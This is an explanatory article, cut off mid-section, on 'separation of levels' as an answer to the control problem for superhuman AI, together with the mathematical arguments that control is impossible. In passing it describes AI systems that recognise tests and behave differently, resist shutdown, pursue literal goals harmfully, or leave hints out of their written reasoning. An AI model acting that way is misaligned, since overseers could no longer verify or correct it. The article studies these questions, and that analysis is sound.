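# Separation of Levels as an Answer to the Control Problem for Superhuman AI

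## What is the proposal, and who has made it?

Separation of levels is a proposed answer to the control problem for superhuman AI, which is the problem of keeping an AI system that outperforms humans in nearly all intellectual work, including planning and research, from acting against human interests. Most people who work on the problem look for ways to shape or restrain such a system. A few writers think that neither will work, or that neither will matter in the long run, because humans and superhuman AI will come to live apart, drawing on different resources, acting at different scales and affecting each other little. These writers have put the idea forward mainly in essays, talks and interviews, and they disagree about much, including whether the separation will happen by itself.

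### The control problem and its two usual answers

An ordinary machine is easy to control because an engineer can inspect it, test it, and take it out of service if it fails. Each of these gets harder when the machine plans better than the engineer does. The engineer may not be able to tell a good plan from a harmful one. The system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. If a shutdown would interfere with the system's goal, the system also has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

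An AI could cause this kind of harm without malice. Suppose an operator puts an AI in charge of a country's electricity grid and tells it to keep the supply stable. Customers are a large source of instability, so a system that took the instruction literally, and had the means, could score very well by cutting off power to most of them. More generally, energy, materials and freedom from interference help with almost any large goal, so a system with harmless-looking goals could still end up competing with people for all three.

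One usual answer is alignment, which means giving an AI goals that lead it to act as its makers or humanity would want. Developers currently attempt this mostly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model does much of the rating, using a written list of principles. Alignment can fail if the developers choose goals that stop making sense in situations they did not foresee, or if the system never acquires the goals and only learns to behave well where people can see it. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, is partly an attempt to distinguish a system that has the goals from one that only behaves as if it does.

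The other usual answer is containment, which leaves the system's goals alone and limits what it can do. Developers can run it on computers with no outside connection, withhold tools and passwords, have people or other software check its actions, and keep the means to switch it off. But a perfectly sealed system would be useless because people couldn't get its answers, and any answer that changes what people do affects the world. Useful containment therefore needs openings, and the people or software checking the system have to understand what passes through them.

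Developers can and do combine alignment with containment. Either way, safety depends on the AI's goals staying good or its containment holding as it improves. Under separation of levels, humans would be safe even if the AI had goals no human would endorse and nobody was guarding it, provided that its activities and concerns lay elsewhere.

Most writing on the control problem treats indifference, meaning having no preference about what happens to humans, as a danger, because an indifferent system that needs the land under a city has no reason to leave the city standing. Advocates of separation accept that the system may be just as indifferent, but they expect it not to need the land.

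### The argument of *The Observer's Trap*

*The Observer's Trap*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer telegraph-stego, gives the most explicit version of the proposal. It was published on 6 March 2026 on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish posts. The essay is the fourth part of telegraph-stego's eight-part series *AI as Civilizational Phase Transition*, which ended on 8 April with *The Oldest Currency* (2026).

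The starting point is a disagreement with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. On telegraph-stego's reading, Amodei expects AI to surpass Nobel laureates in virtually every field of thought within one to two years. He also expects interpretability tools, with 2027 as the target, that can detect a deceptive model before it does harm. If the first expectation comes true, telegraph-stego argues, the second almost certainly will not, because a mouse with a brain scanner could not find out what a human is planning. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

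1. Humans cannot control a superhuman AI. A system cannot fully verify one more complex than itself, a claim that telegraph-stego rests on algorithmic information theory, and a superhuman AI would also model its inspectors and work against them.
2. Humans and AI are the same kind of thing. Both are dissipative structures, that is, arrangements that keep up their order by using energy and shedding heat, and both work by minimising errors of prediction.
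3. Nature builds level upon level. Quarks came first, then atoms, cells, organisms and social systems, and "techno-cognitive systems" come next.
4. Each new level leaves the old one in existence and moves to its own scale. Superhuman AI will move to stellar energy and space infrastructure, while humans keep to health, reproduction and subjective experience.
5. The levels are then indifferent to each other. Bacteria did not notice the arrival of multicellular life, and ants have no control over tectonic plates and no need of it.
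6. Only the transition period is dangerous. AI still runs on the data, capital, markets and energy that humans use, and it competes for them until it moves away.

According to telegraph-stego, control is both impossible and unnecessary, and people should instead work on "transition architecture", meaning ways to get through the period before the levels diverge. The essay describes decades of chaos during that period, which is short compared with the whole process but long for a person living through it.

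The argument has two independent halves. Step 1 is about whether humans can control a superhuman AI, and steps 2 to 5 are about whether they need to. Someone could accept that control is impossible and expect a catastrophe, or think that control is feasible and still expect AI to leave. The essay's move from despair about control to a fairly calm ending depends on both halves, and step 6 limits that calm to those who live to see the separation completed.

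telegraph-stego attaches several caveats. Partial control does work, since people do not fully verify one another and society functions anyway; whether partial control would be enough against a vastly superior system is an open question. Current models are clearly not superhuman. The trouble is that nobody will know when that changes, because humans design the benchmarks and can only test what humans can check. Nor does the essay guarantee that humans will survive, although it treats the continued growth of complexity as something that follows from physics.

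telegraph-stego describes the essay as "co-created with Claude", the AI model made by Amodei's company, and admits that the arguments may be real insights or may be a series of criticisms that the model assembled to suit its user's existing opinions. telegraph-stego advises readers to trust neither author and to check the logic.

telegraph-stego makes some fairly conventional suggestions for the time before separation. One is to replace today's empirical methods of control with a mathematical theory. Another is to give independent auditors access to the weights and architecture of AI models, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities. The essay also proposes international agreements, citing the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 as a precedent, and real-time monitoring of which jobs AI displaces and how fast. telegraph-stego calls these directions rather than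 solutions.

### Bardi, Schmidhuber and the older forecasts

Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who writes about the depletion of natural resources, reaches a similar view from ecology in *The Limits to AIs*. He signs the essay "with Claude", so the same model was involved in both of these statements of the idea, which is a reason for caution in counting them as independent discoveries.

Bardi begins with the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species cannot coexist indefinitely on the same limiting resource. He thinks it applies to AI whether or not AI systems feel or want anything, because it requires only things that get copied, differ from one another, and succeed or fail at different rates. In AI, these are model weights, architectures and training methods. People currently decide which of them to copy, but Bardi expects humans to have less say as AI systems increasingly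 train and evaluate each other. He foresees AI and humans competing for land, which AI would need for solar panels and humans for crops. He says humans would lose this competition without some escape.

Bardi compares his solution to the treeline, the altitude above which trees cannot grow but grasses can. Both need sunlight, and in most places trees outcompete grasses by shading them, but above the treeline grasses grow without that competition. Bardi expects a similar boundary between humans and AI. AI would put its solar panels where sunlight is most plentiful, especially in orbit, and might keep some of the Earth's equatorial regions. Humans would have the temperate and polar regions, where he imagines a smaller population with less technology, living among the remains of a civilisation that has already dug up most of the minerals.

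Unlike telegraph-stego, Bardi allows a fair amount of contact between the two sides. The AIs in orbit would exchange data with the Earth. Humans would know about them and might have cultural, and perhaps commercial, exchanges with them. AIs might find that living cells make some organic compounds better than any factory in space can, which Bardi thinks would give them a reason to keep the Earth's climate stable. He says the ecological argument does not settle how the two sides will treat each other. Species in separate niches can ignore one another, gradually stop understanding each other, or recognise each other as kindred minds and keep talking. In a closing part that he labels highly speculative, he guesses that the AIs will be benevolent, like the Hain of Ursula Le Guin's novels, an old and powerful civilisation that watches over younger ones without ruling them.

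Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has been forecasting an AI exodus for much longer. He presents it as a prediction about where AI will go, not as an answer to the control problem, and the reassurance for humans follows from that prediction. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that at a WIRED event in 2016 he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050. He expected AI to spread through the galaxy a few million years later, not by the 2050s as the headline says. He said that humans would not play a big role out there and that he was fine with that.

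The following June he gave a keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he told the audience that AIs would realise, as humans did long ago, that most resources lie outside the biosphere. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He now expected AI to cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, starting this century, in a way that humans could not follow.

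In organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript of one of his talks, Schmidhuber distinguishes AIs that imitate humans from AIs that set their own goals. He thinks that an AI without the freedom to set its own goals will never become as smart as one that has it, and his forecast is about the self-directed kind. He expects these AIs to solve many problems that humans care about, then go where the matter and energy are to build more and bigger AIs.

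Schmidhuber says the AI scientists of the future will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. He returned to the subject in an interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025) dates to 16 January 2025. VoiceRank, a website that carries podcast descriptions, summarises what appears to be the same interview. In that summary, he dismisses the fear of a conflict between humans and AI. He expects superintelligent AIs to be fascinated by their origins and motivated to protect life, but to care more about one another and about expanding into the cosmos than about anything on Earth. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes him naming only two limits on AI self-improvement, the speed of light and the available computing power.

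The idea of machines leaving Earth is older still. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent robots leaving Earth and spreading through space in *Robot* (1999). Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, expected a violent political conflict between people who want to build machines far above the human level and people who want to ban them. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he considered the possibility that the builders would leave Earth and make their machines elsewhere.

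### Natural and arranged separation

Moravec has the robots decide to leave, whereas de Garis considered the possibility that humans would choose the site before the machines exist. The same difference appears in all the more recent statements, and it gives two versions of the proposal. In natural separation, the levels separate without anyone designing it. In arranged separation, people, AI systems or both set up the boundary and maintain it. Humans only have to get through the transition period if separation is natural, but an arranged separation needs somebody to pay for it, agree to it and keep it in force.

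The authors also differ over the interface, meaning what passes between the two levels, such as messages, goods, energy, waste or force. Either a natural or an arranged separation could allow much or little to pass.

*The Observer's Trap* describes a natural separation with almost no interface. AI moves away because new levels do that, and afterwards AI and humans matter to each other about as much as an anthill matters to a continental plate. telegraph-stego keeps to the natural version in the next part of the series, *The Last Biological Engineer*, dated 19 March 2026, and argues that Elon Musk is carrying out the separation without intending to. On this account, each of his steps was a commercial answer to the last bottleneck: he built rockets, lacked payloads for them, created the satellite network Starlink to fill them, built bigger rockets, and then proposed data centres in orbit. telegraph-stego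 also goes further on timing than in the previous essay, claiming that the informational branch had already passed the fork with the biological branch in the previous two years, without anyone noticing.

Two earlier parts of the series, published on the same day as *The Observer's Trap*, read quite differently because they call for humans to arrange the separation. In *What To Do*, telegraph-stego recommends deliberately moving computing infrastructure off the planet so that AI and humans stop competing for the Earth's resources, and calls investment in space "species-level security policy". *What Will Emerge* similarly advises that the best thing humans can do with their money is to help intelligence leave. The proposal also includes international agreements on what AI should optimise, which is close to alignment by treaty.

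The interface is also larger in these two parts. telegraph-stego expects two economies to form within fifteen to thirty years, one among AI systems, with energy or computation as its currency, and one among humans. Human money would be worthless in the AI economy, but the AI economy would still subsidize the human one, because a stable planet is a more efficient base for expansion than an unstable one. Humans would depend on this subsidy, so the arrangement is far from one in which the two levels do not notice each other.

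*The Oldest Currency*, the last part of the proposal, nearly reverses it. Written by telegraph-stego about a month after *The Observer's Trap*, it describes humans and AI as two halves of a single organism. The human decides what must hold true of a piece of work, the AI generates the work, the human looks at the result and corrects the requirements, and the cycle repeats. The comparison changes from bacteria that live on undisturbed to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer live outside it. The timetable in *What Will Emerge* offers one way to reconcile this with the rest of the proposal, since it puts symbiosis five to fifteen years ahead and divergence after that. But *The Oldest Currency* sets no end to the partnership and presents it as more durable than human independence.

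Bardi's proposal is mostly a form of natural separation. Nobody sets his treeline, which falls wherever solar panels stop being worth the minerals needed to make them. His interface is wider than the one in *The Observer's Trap* and includes data, conversation, some trade, and perhaps AI management of the climate. Only his speculative ending describes something like an arrangement. In it, the Hain have chosen to leave the younger worlds alone after catastrophes of their own, so the boundary lasts only as long as they keep to that choice.

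Schmidhuber's separation is entirely natural, since AIs leave for resources elsewhere without anyone sending them. He allows a narrower interface than Bardi does, consisting largely of the AIs' attention to humans. AIs would study the civilisation that produced them and would have some motive to protect it, while humans have no means of following them and, in his account, no part in what they do next. Schmidhuber expects AI to take a minor interest in humans, whereas telegraph-stego, in *The Observer's Trap*, rests human safety on AI's indifference to them.

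## Does it follow from mathematics that humans cannot control a superhuman AI?

*The Observer's Trap* begins its case for separation with this claim: "A system of complexity N cannot fully verify a system of complexity >N." telegraph-stego attributes it to algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information an object contains, and adds that people can argue with predictions but not with constraints. The claim is not a theorem, and on the natural reading it is false. If it were a theorem, better engineering would not help. Some related impossibility theorems do, however, limit what anyone can know about an AI.

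### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

The measure telegraph-stego refers to is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a few lines of code will generate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be output by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

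No program of any size can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) for every string x. According to telegraph-stego, a verifier simpler than an object cannot compute the object's complexity, which suggests that a more complex verifier could. Suppose that a program C, which is c bits long, could compute K(x) for every x. A second program could then go through all strings in order, use C to find the complexity of each, and print the first string whose complexity is greater than n. The second program contains C, the number n and a little code to join them, so its length is about c + log₂ n bits plus a constant, which is smaller than n when n is large enough. It would then have printed a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Making C bigger doesn't help, because one can always choose a bigger n.

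For any single object, however, a very short program does give the right number. If K(x) is 5,000, the program "print 5000" will do. The difficulty is knowing that 5,000 is right, and Chaitin's theorem limits what can be proved about this. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin studied formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could list all the theorems. He proved that every consistent formal system able to express elementary facts about programs has some limit L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any particular x, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings. L is roughly the length of a program that lists the system's theorems. The proof uses the same trick as before, with a program that searches for a proof that some string has complexity above L and then prints that string.

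This may be the source of telegraph-stego's formula, since it implies that a system of limited size cannot prove that things are more complex than a certain amount. But it rules out only proofs that an object has no short description. The system can still prove many other things about the object. For example, a program might contain a billion random digits, do some elaborate calculation with them, and print only the last digit of the result. Its Kolmogorov complexity is around three billion bits, but anyone can read its final line and prove that it never prints a number above nine, without knowing its complexity or looking at the random digits.

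Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of ability. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from the rules of Go and learned to play far better than any human by playing against itself. In principle, the training code and a starting value for the random numbers are enough to regenerate the finished player, so its complexity could easily be lower than that of a folder of photographs. telegraph-stego is probably right that a mouse with a brain scanner would fail to understand a human plan, but this is an intuition about ability that algorithmic information theory doesn't support.

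### Checking a proof that one could not have found

Mathematicians already use a weak verifier to check work by something more capable. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. Its kernel, a fairly small program, does this by applying fixed rules of inference. The kernel would never find a proof of anything hard, but it can check a proof of any length, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

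On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and fall into 372 families of related results. People have struggled to read them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the manuscript on one of the colleague's favourite problems. However, about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, so a computer can confirm that those arguments are valid even if no human has followed them.

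The rest depend on human readers to check them, and the release contained mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some of them to repair proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but Infobae reports that he worries about the majority that nobody has verified in Lean.

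Lean's kernel confirms only that a conclusion follows from the definitions as someone wrote them in Lean. A person still has to decide whether that conclusion is the one they wanted. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

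Lean needs a complete written proof, but interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, allow a weak verifier to become almost certain of a claim by questioning a strong prover. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are different colours, the friend can always tell. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so twenty correct answers give the man very good evidence of a difference he can't see.

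In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a fast verifier with a source of random numbers can check the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE by questioning a sufficiently powerful prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took, including finding the winner in many board games on very large boards. Even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power, the verifier will catch a false claim with overwhelming probability, so superior intelligence alone doesn't let a prover cheat. However, the prover may have to do so much work that the method could be impractical for hard problems, even with a superhuman AI. Both sides also need an exact mathematical statement of the claim.

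### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any kind of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No general test can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

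Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the halting problem directly to AI safety. They imagine a perfect harm detector, which takes any program and its input and reports correctly whether running it would harm humans. Then they construct a program that would defeat it:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I without any contact with the outside world and, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
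3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it does not.
4. A perfect harm detector could therefore tell whether T stops on I, for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so there is no perfect harm detector.

The proof is correct. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and they conclude that no one can compute how to contain it. But a laptop with enough memory can also run any program, so by the same reasoning a laptop would be impossible to contain. Nobody has a test that works for every program a laptop might run, but an owner who wants to be safe can choose which programs to run.

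The answer depends heavily on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A guard who stopped every program would keep people safe but would not meet this definition. A more useful guard, who admits a program only if it comes with a safety proof she can check, would not meet it either. She would turn away some harmless programs that nobody has proved safe, but she need never admit a harmful one. She would also turn away HaltHarm, unless somebody could prove that T never stops. Rice's theorem rules out a guard who judges every program correctly, but it does not rule out a safety proof for a particular program that was designed to be checked.

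Alfonseca and colleagues use an example that shows how much the general problem can differ from a particular case. Among very simple machines with the same number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No program can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016 the five-state case was still open, because nobody could prove that about forty of the machines would run for ever. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all of them in 2024 and checked the result with Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. With six states, whether some machines stop depends on unsolved mathematical problems, so particular cases can be extremely hard too. A designer who wants a proof would do well to avoid such programs.

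Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify software for train scheduling and similar uses, but they say the techniques work only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, since people can write an easily checked program in a language that also permits uncheckable ones. The input is a more serious problem, because a proof about a program's effect on the world needs a mathematical description of the world.

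### The June 2026 paper on self-modifying AI

The most ambitious recent attempt to draw a conclusion about AI from these theorems is a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers both an AI that stays fixed and one that rewrites its own code, and concludes that no AI can both be fully general and have a lasting certificate of safety.

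For the fixed case, Gumbau Mezquita adds Trakhtenbrot's theorem to Rice's. He agrees that because real computers are finite, a verifier could in principle check one particular system by going through every state. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so no general method can certify safety on all possible finite hardware. Even for one system, he adds, the check is as hard in the worst case as any problem in PSPACE. He sums this up as a trilemma: no verifier can be at once sound (never passing an unsafe system), complete (passing every safe one) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time).

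The trilemma is less restrictive than it sounds. The guard who insists on proofs has given up completeness and loses some opportunities as a result. And Shamir showed that a weak verifier can check a powerful prover's answers to problems in PSPACE, so the difficulty applies to a verifier working without help from the system under inspection.

For self-modifying programs, Gumbau Mezquita introduces an update rule that takes the code of one version and returns the code of the next. His main theorem is about whether a program keeps its safety status through an update, so that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. Since some programs keep their status and others don't, Rice's theorem implies that, under conditions that make keeping it a property of the program's behaviour, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does.

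He then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the current version is known to be safe. This doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update rule always produces a program that answers at most one input. Every updated version is therefore predictably unsafe, and only the safety of the current version is undecidable.

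Some update rules do prevent any general method from predicting, for all programs, whether the next version will be safe. For example, suppose that "safe" means answering zero to question one, and that the update replaces the program's answer to question one with its answer to question two. Knowing that the current version is safe then doesn't help predict whether the next one will be. But not every rule that meets the theorem's conditions has this effect, and developers have some choice about which rule to use.

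Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point himself. He says the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. He also discusses proof-carrying code, which may run only if it comes with a proof of safety. He objects that this would block some legitimate actions whose proofs are too complicated, and would force the system to pause after each change. These are real drawbacks, and a developer in a race might refuse to accept them, but the obstacle would then be competition rather than a limit on what can be computed.

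Another of his theorems is about verifiers that observe a system's behavior on a finite set of inputs. For any such verifier that accepts faultless results, there is a sequence of unsafe systems that all pass inspection, because each behaves well on the inspected inputs and badly on others. This is true and almost obvious, and it's a good reason not to rely on testing alone. The theorem doesn't cover a verifier that reads a proof, since a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs, such as a proof that doubling any whole number gives an even one.

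The same gap weakens his argument against using one AI to supervise another. He reasons that an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the AI it supervises, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. The Lean kernel is a counterexample for any property that someone can state and prove formally. It is much weaker than the systems whose proofs it checks, and it does not rewrite itself.

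Gumbau Mezquita says that his results do not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. He writes that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

### Arguments from definitions and worst cases

A shorter argument for impossibility does not rely on computation. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and that whoever limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. On this argument, an AI that a human could limit would not be a superintelligence.

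The answer depends on the premise about limits. Rudnick himself brings up a fungus that controls a more intelligent ant by invading its muscles and making it climb a plant and bite down on a leaf. He replies that his premise is only about superintelligences, so the ant is not strictly a counterexample. That saves the premise from refutation, but it also removes the most natural reason to believe it. If less intelligent things can sometimes control more intelligent ones, there must be a further reason why they can't control a superintelligence, and the definition of "superintelligence" doesn't provide one.

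The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He criticizes researchers for assuming that the control problem has a solution when they haven't shown that it does. He grants that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but his concern is the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He thinks humans can at best make such an AI safer, never 100% safe.

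Yampolskiy chooses the hardest case because a solution to it would also cover the easier ones. But showing that the hardest case is impossible doesn't show that the easier ones are. Humans might be unable to control a system that rewrites itself without restriction and still be able to control one that accepts only proven changes. His standard of 100% safety also makes the conclusion much easier to reach. He defends it by saying that there is no such thing as partial safety when the existence of humanity is at stake. But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and an even chance both fail that standard, and it would be very odd not to care about the difference.

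His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. The failure of these impossibility arguments shows at most that the question is still open, not that control is possible.

### What nobody can yet state or test

The strongest point for telegraph-stego's pessimism is that proof checking needs an exact statement to prove. Mathematicians agree well enough on the Navier–Stokes problem to compare a Lean statement with it, but nobody has an agreed formal statement of "do no harm in the world". Yampolskiy collects dozens of definitions of the control problem and its relatives, ranging from strict human control to an AI that simply does not "want to do bad things". He also quotes Worley's mathematical definition, on which an AI is aligned with humanity if it likes one outcome at least as much as another whenever humanity does. To use it, someone would have to write down humanity's ranking of outcomes,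 and Worley warns that humanity may not have consistent preferences. Humans might therefore be unable to give sensible instructions even to an obedient superintelligence.

Smaller claims are easier to make exact. Engineers could try to prove that the AI running an electricity grid never sends a disconnection command to a hospital. They could not prove in the same way that its decisions will never harm anyone, because that depends on weather, equipment, other people and anything else their model leaves out. Today's AI is also unlike a program designed to be checked. A large model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a proof of anything like general good conduct for one. Perhaps a superhuman AI could design a successor that comes with such a proof, much as OpenAI's model produces theorems, but nobody knows whether that successor could be as capable as a system built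 without the need for a proof.

Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests and inspection, and a capable system may act differently when someone is examining it. Even software without superhuman intelligence can do this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI that is better than its examiners at recognising a test would be harder to catch this way.

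Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but it is an incomplete record. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that used a planted hint to reach an answer often didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but it provides much less assurance about a model than the Lean kernel provides about a theorem.

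### From impossible control to separation

Even if someone proved that humans cannot control a superhuman AI, it would not follow that the AI will go away, because the two halves of telegraph-stego's argument are independent. For example, humans cannot control hurricanes, but hurricanes still hit places where people live.

A strong version of the premise would make separation harder to believe in. The claim that an AI will leave and harm no one afterwards is a claim about what it will do, just like the claims that developers want to verify. If humans can verify no such claim about a superhuman AI, they cannot learn by inspecting it that it will leave. An advocate of natural separation therefore has to argue from something outside the AI, such as physics or the location of resources. An arranged separation is even harder to defend if it relies on humans to keep the AI on its side, because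 they would need some control over the AI and some way to verify that it was staying there.

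## What is a level, and are humans and AI on different ones?

The main reason *The Observer's Trap* gives for expecting AI to keep its distance is that humans and AI belong to different levels. telegraph-stego never defines "level" and uses the word in at least four ways. The argument seems persuasive largely because it switches between these meanings.

### Four meanings of "level"

In biology, levels are usually defined by composition. Eronen and Brooks, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describe levels of organization as structures in which the things at each level make up the things at the next. A typical list is atoms, molecules, cells, tissues, organs, organisms, populations, ecosystems and the biosphere. A human body is on a higher level than a liver cell because it is made up of such cells. A mountain is bigger than a mouse but isn't on a higher level in this sense, because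 it isn't made up of mice.

"Level" can also mean size, or the amount of energy something uses. A human body runs on about 100 watts, while a new cluster of AI computers needs hundreds of megawatts, according to telegraph-stego's *What Will Emerge. A Map of New Scarcities and Business Models*. By that measure, the cluster is already millions of times above a person but far below humanity, which uses around 20 terawatts in total. Whether AI is above or below humans therefore depends on how many humans one counts.

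"Level" can also refer to speed. Continental plates move a few centimetres a year, a distance an ant can cross in about a second. *The Observer's Trap* uses Amodei's description of AI systems that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

Finally, a level can be a way of describing something. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, start from the observation that people can explain the world on many levels. An engineer can accurately describe a laptop as a pattern of electric currents or as a machine running a spreadsheet. But the spreadsheet depends on the currents, so spilling coffee on the laptop can stop both.

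Some philosophers would rather drop the word "level". Eronen, in *Levels of Organization*, argues that the most plausible account of levels in the life sciences has fundamental problems, and that better-defined notions such as scale and composition can replace it. One could therefore test the separation-of-levels proposal by replacing "level" with a more exact word at each step of its argument and checking whether the step still holds.

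### How the meaning changes during the argument

telegraph-stego's ladder of quarks, atoms, cells, organisms and social systems is mostly about composition. Cells consist of atoms, and a society consists of organisms. The next step of the argument is that each new level leaves the old one intact and moves to its own scale, which is about size and place. With composition put back in, that step would be that each new whole moves away from its parts. This is false of every rung on the ladder. Atoms do still exist, as telegraph-stego says, but many of them exist inside cells, and no cell has ever gone to live somewhere without atoms.

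The example of indifference is a tectonic plate and an anthill, which differ in size and speed. Neither is part of the other, so the example can't show how a new level relates to the one below it. The claim that humans and AI share the "same math" involves another sense of "level", because it refers to a description that fits both.

*What Will Emerge* has another ladder, from diffusion through convection, life and intelligence to AI. Here telegraph-stego ranks ways of using up differences in energy, and the higher levels are no longer made of the lower ones, since living things don't consist of convection. The same essay predicts that human and AI economies will separate because systems with different timescales and spatial scales cannot share one economic circuit. But such systems already share one. For example, some trading firms hold a share for less than a second and some pension funds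 hold one for decades, and they can buy it from each other.

Umerez (2016) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver as saying that "things at different levels of organization . . . do not causally interact". This claim is about wholes and their parts, so it doesn't give the proposal what it needs, though it may sound as if it does. A heart doesn't bump into its own muscle cells as one billiard ball bumps into another, because the heart consists of those cells. On this view, the heart and its cells don't interact because they are too closely connected to count as separate things, but the cells can still be harmed when the heart fails.

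### Levels that barely interact

The best formal account of weakly connected levels comes from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), by the economists Albert Ando and Herbert Simon. It studies systems that consist of groups of variables, with strong links inside each group and weak ones between groups. Simon calls this near-decomposability. It makes precise the idea that two levels hardly affect each other, and it doesn't require either group to be bigger, faster or more complex than the other.

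In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explains it with a building that is perfectly insulated from the outside. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

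In general, each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, the others affect it only through their totals or averages, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow what happens next.

A small calculation shows how the two results fit together. Take four numbers in two pairs. Pair A starts at 100 and 60, with an average of 80, and pair B starts at 30 and 10, with an average of 20. At each step every number takes 30% of its new value from its partner, 0.1% from the average of the other pair, and the remaining 69.9% from its own old value. For the first number in pair A, this gives:

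a₁′ = 0.699a₁ + 0.3a₂ + 0.001B

Here a₁ and a₂ are the old values in pair A, B is the old average of the other pair, and a₁′ is the new value. The equation for a₂′ is the same with a₁ and a₂ exchanged. Subtracting one from the other shows what happens inside the pair, and averaging them shows what happens between the pairs, where A is the average of pair A:

a₁′ − a₂′ = 0.399(a₁ − a₂)

A′ − B′ = 0.998(A − B)

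So the difference within a pair shrinks by about 60% at every step. The numbers in pair A start 40 apart and are less than half a unit apart after five steps. The difference between the two pairs' averages shrinks by only 0.2% a step. It starts at 60, is still above 59 after five steps, and takes about 346 steps to halve.

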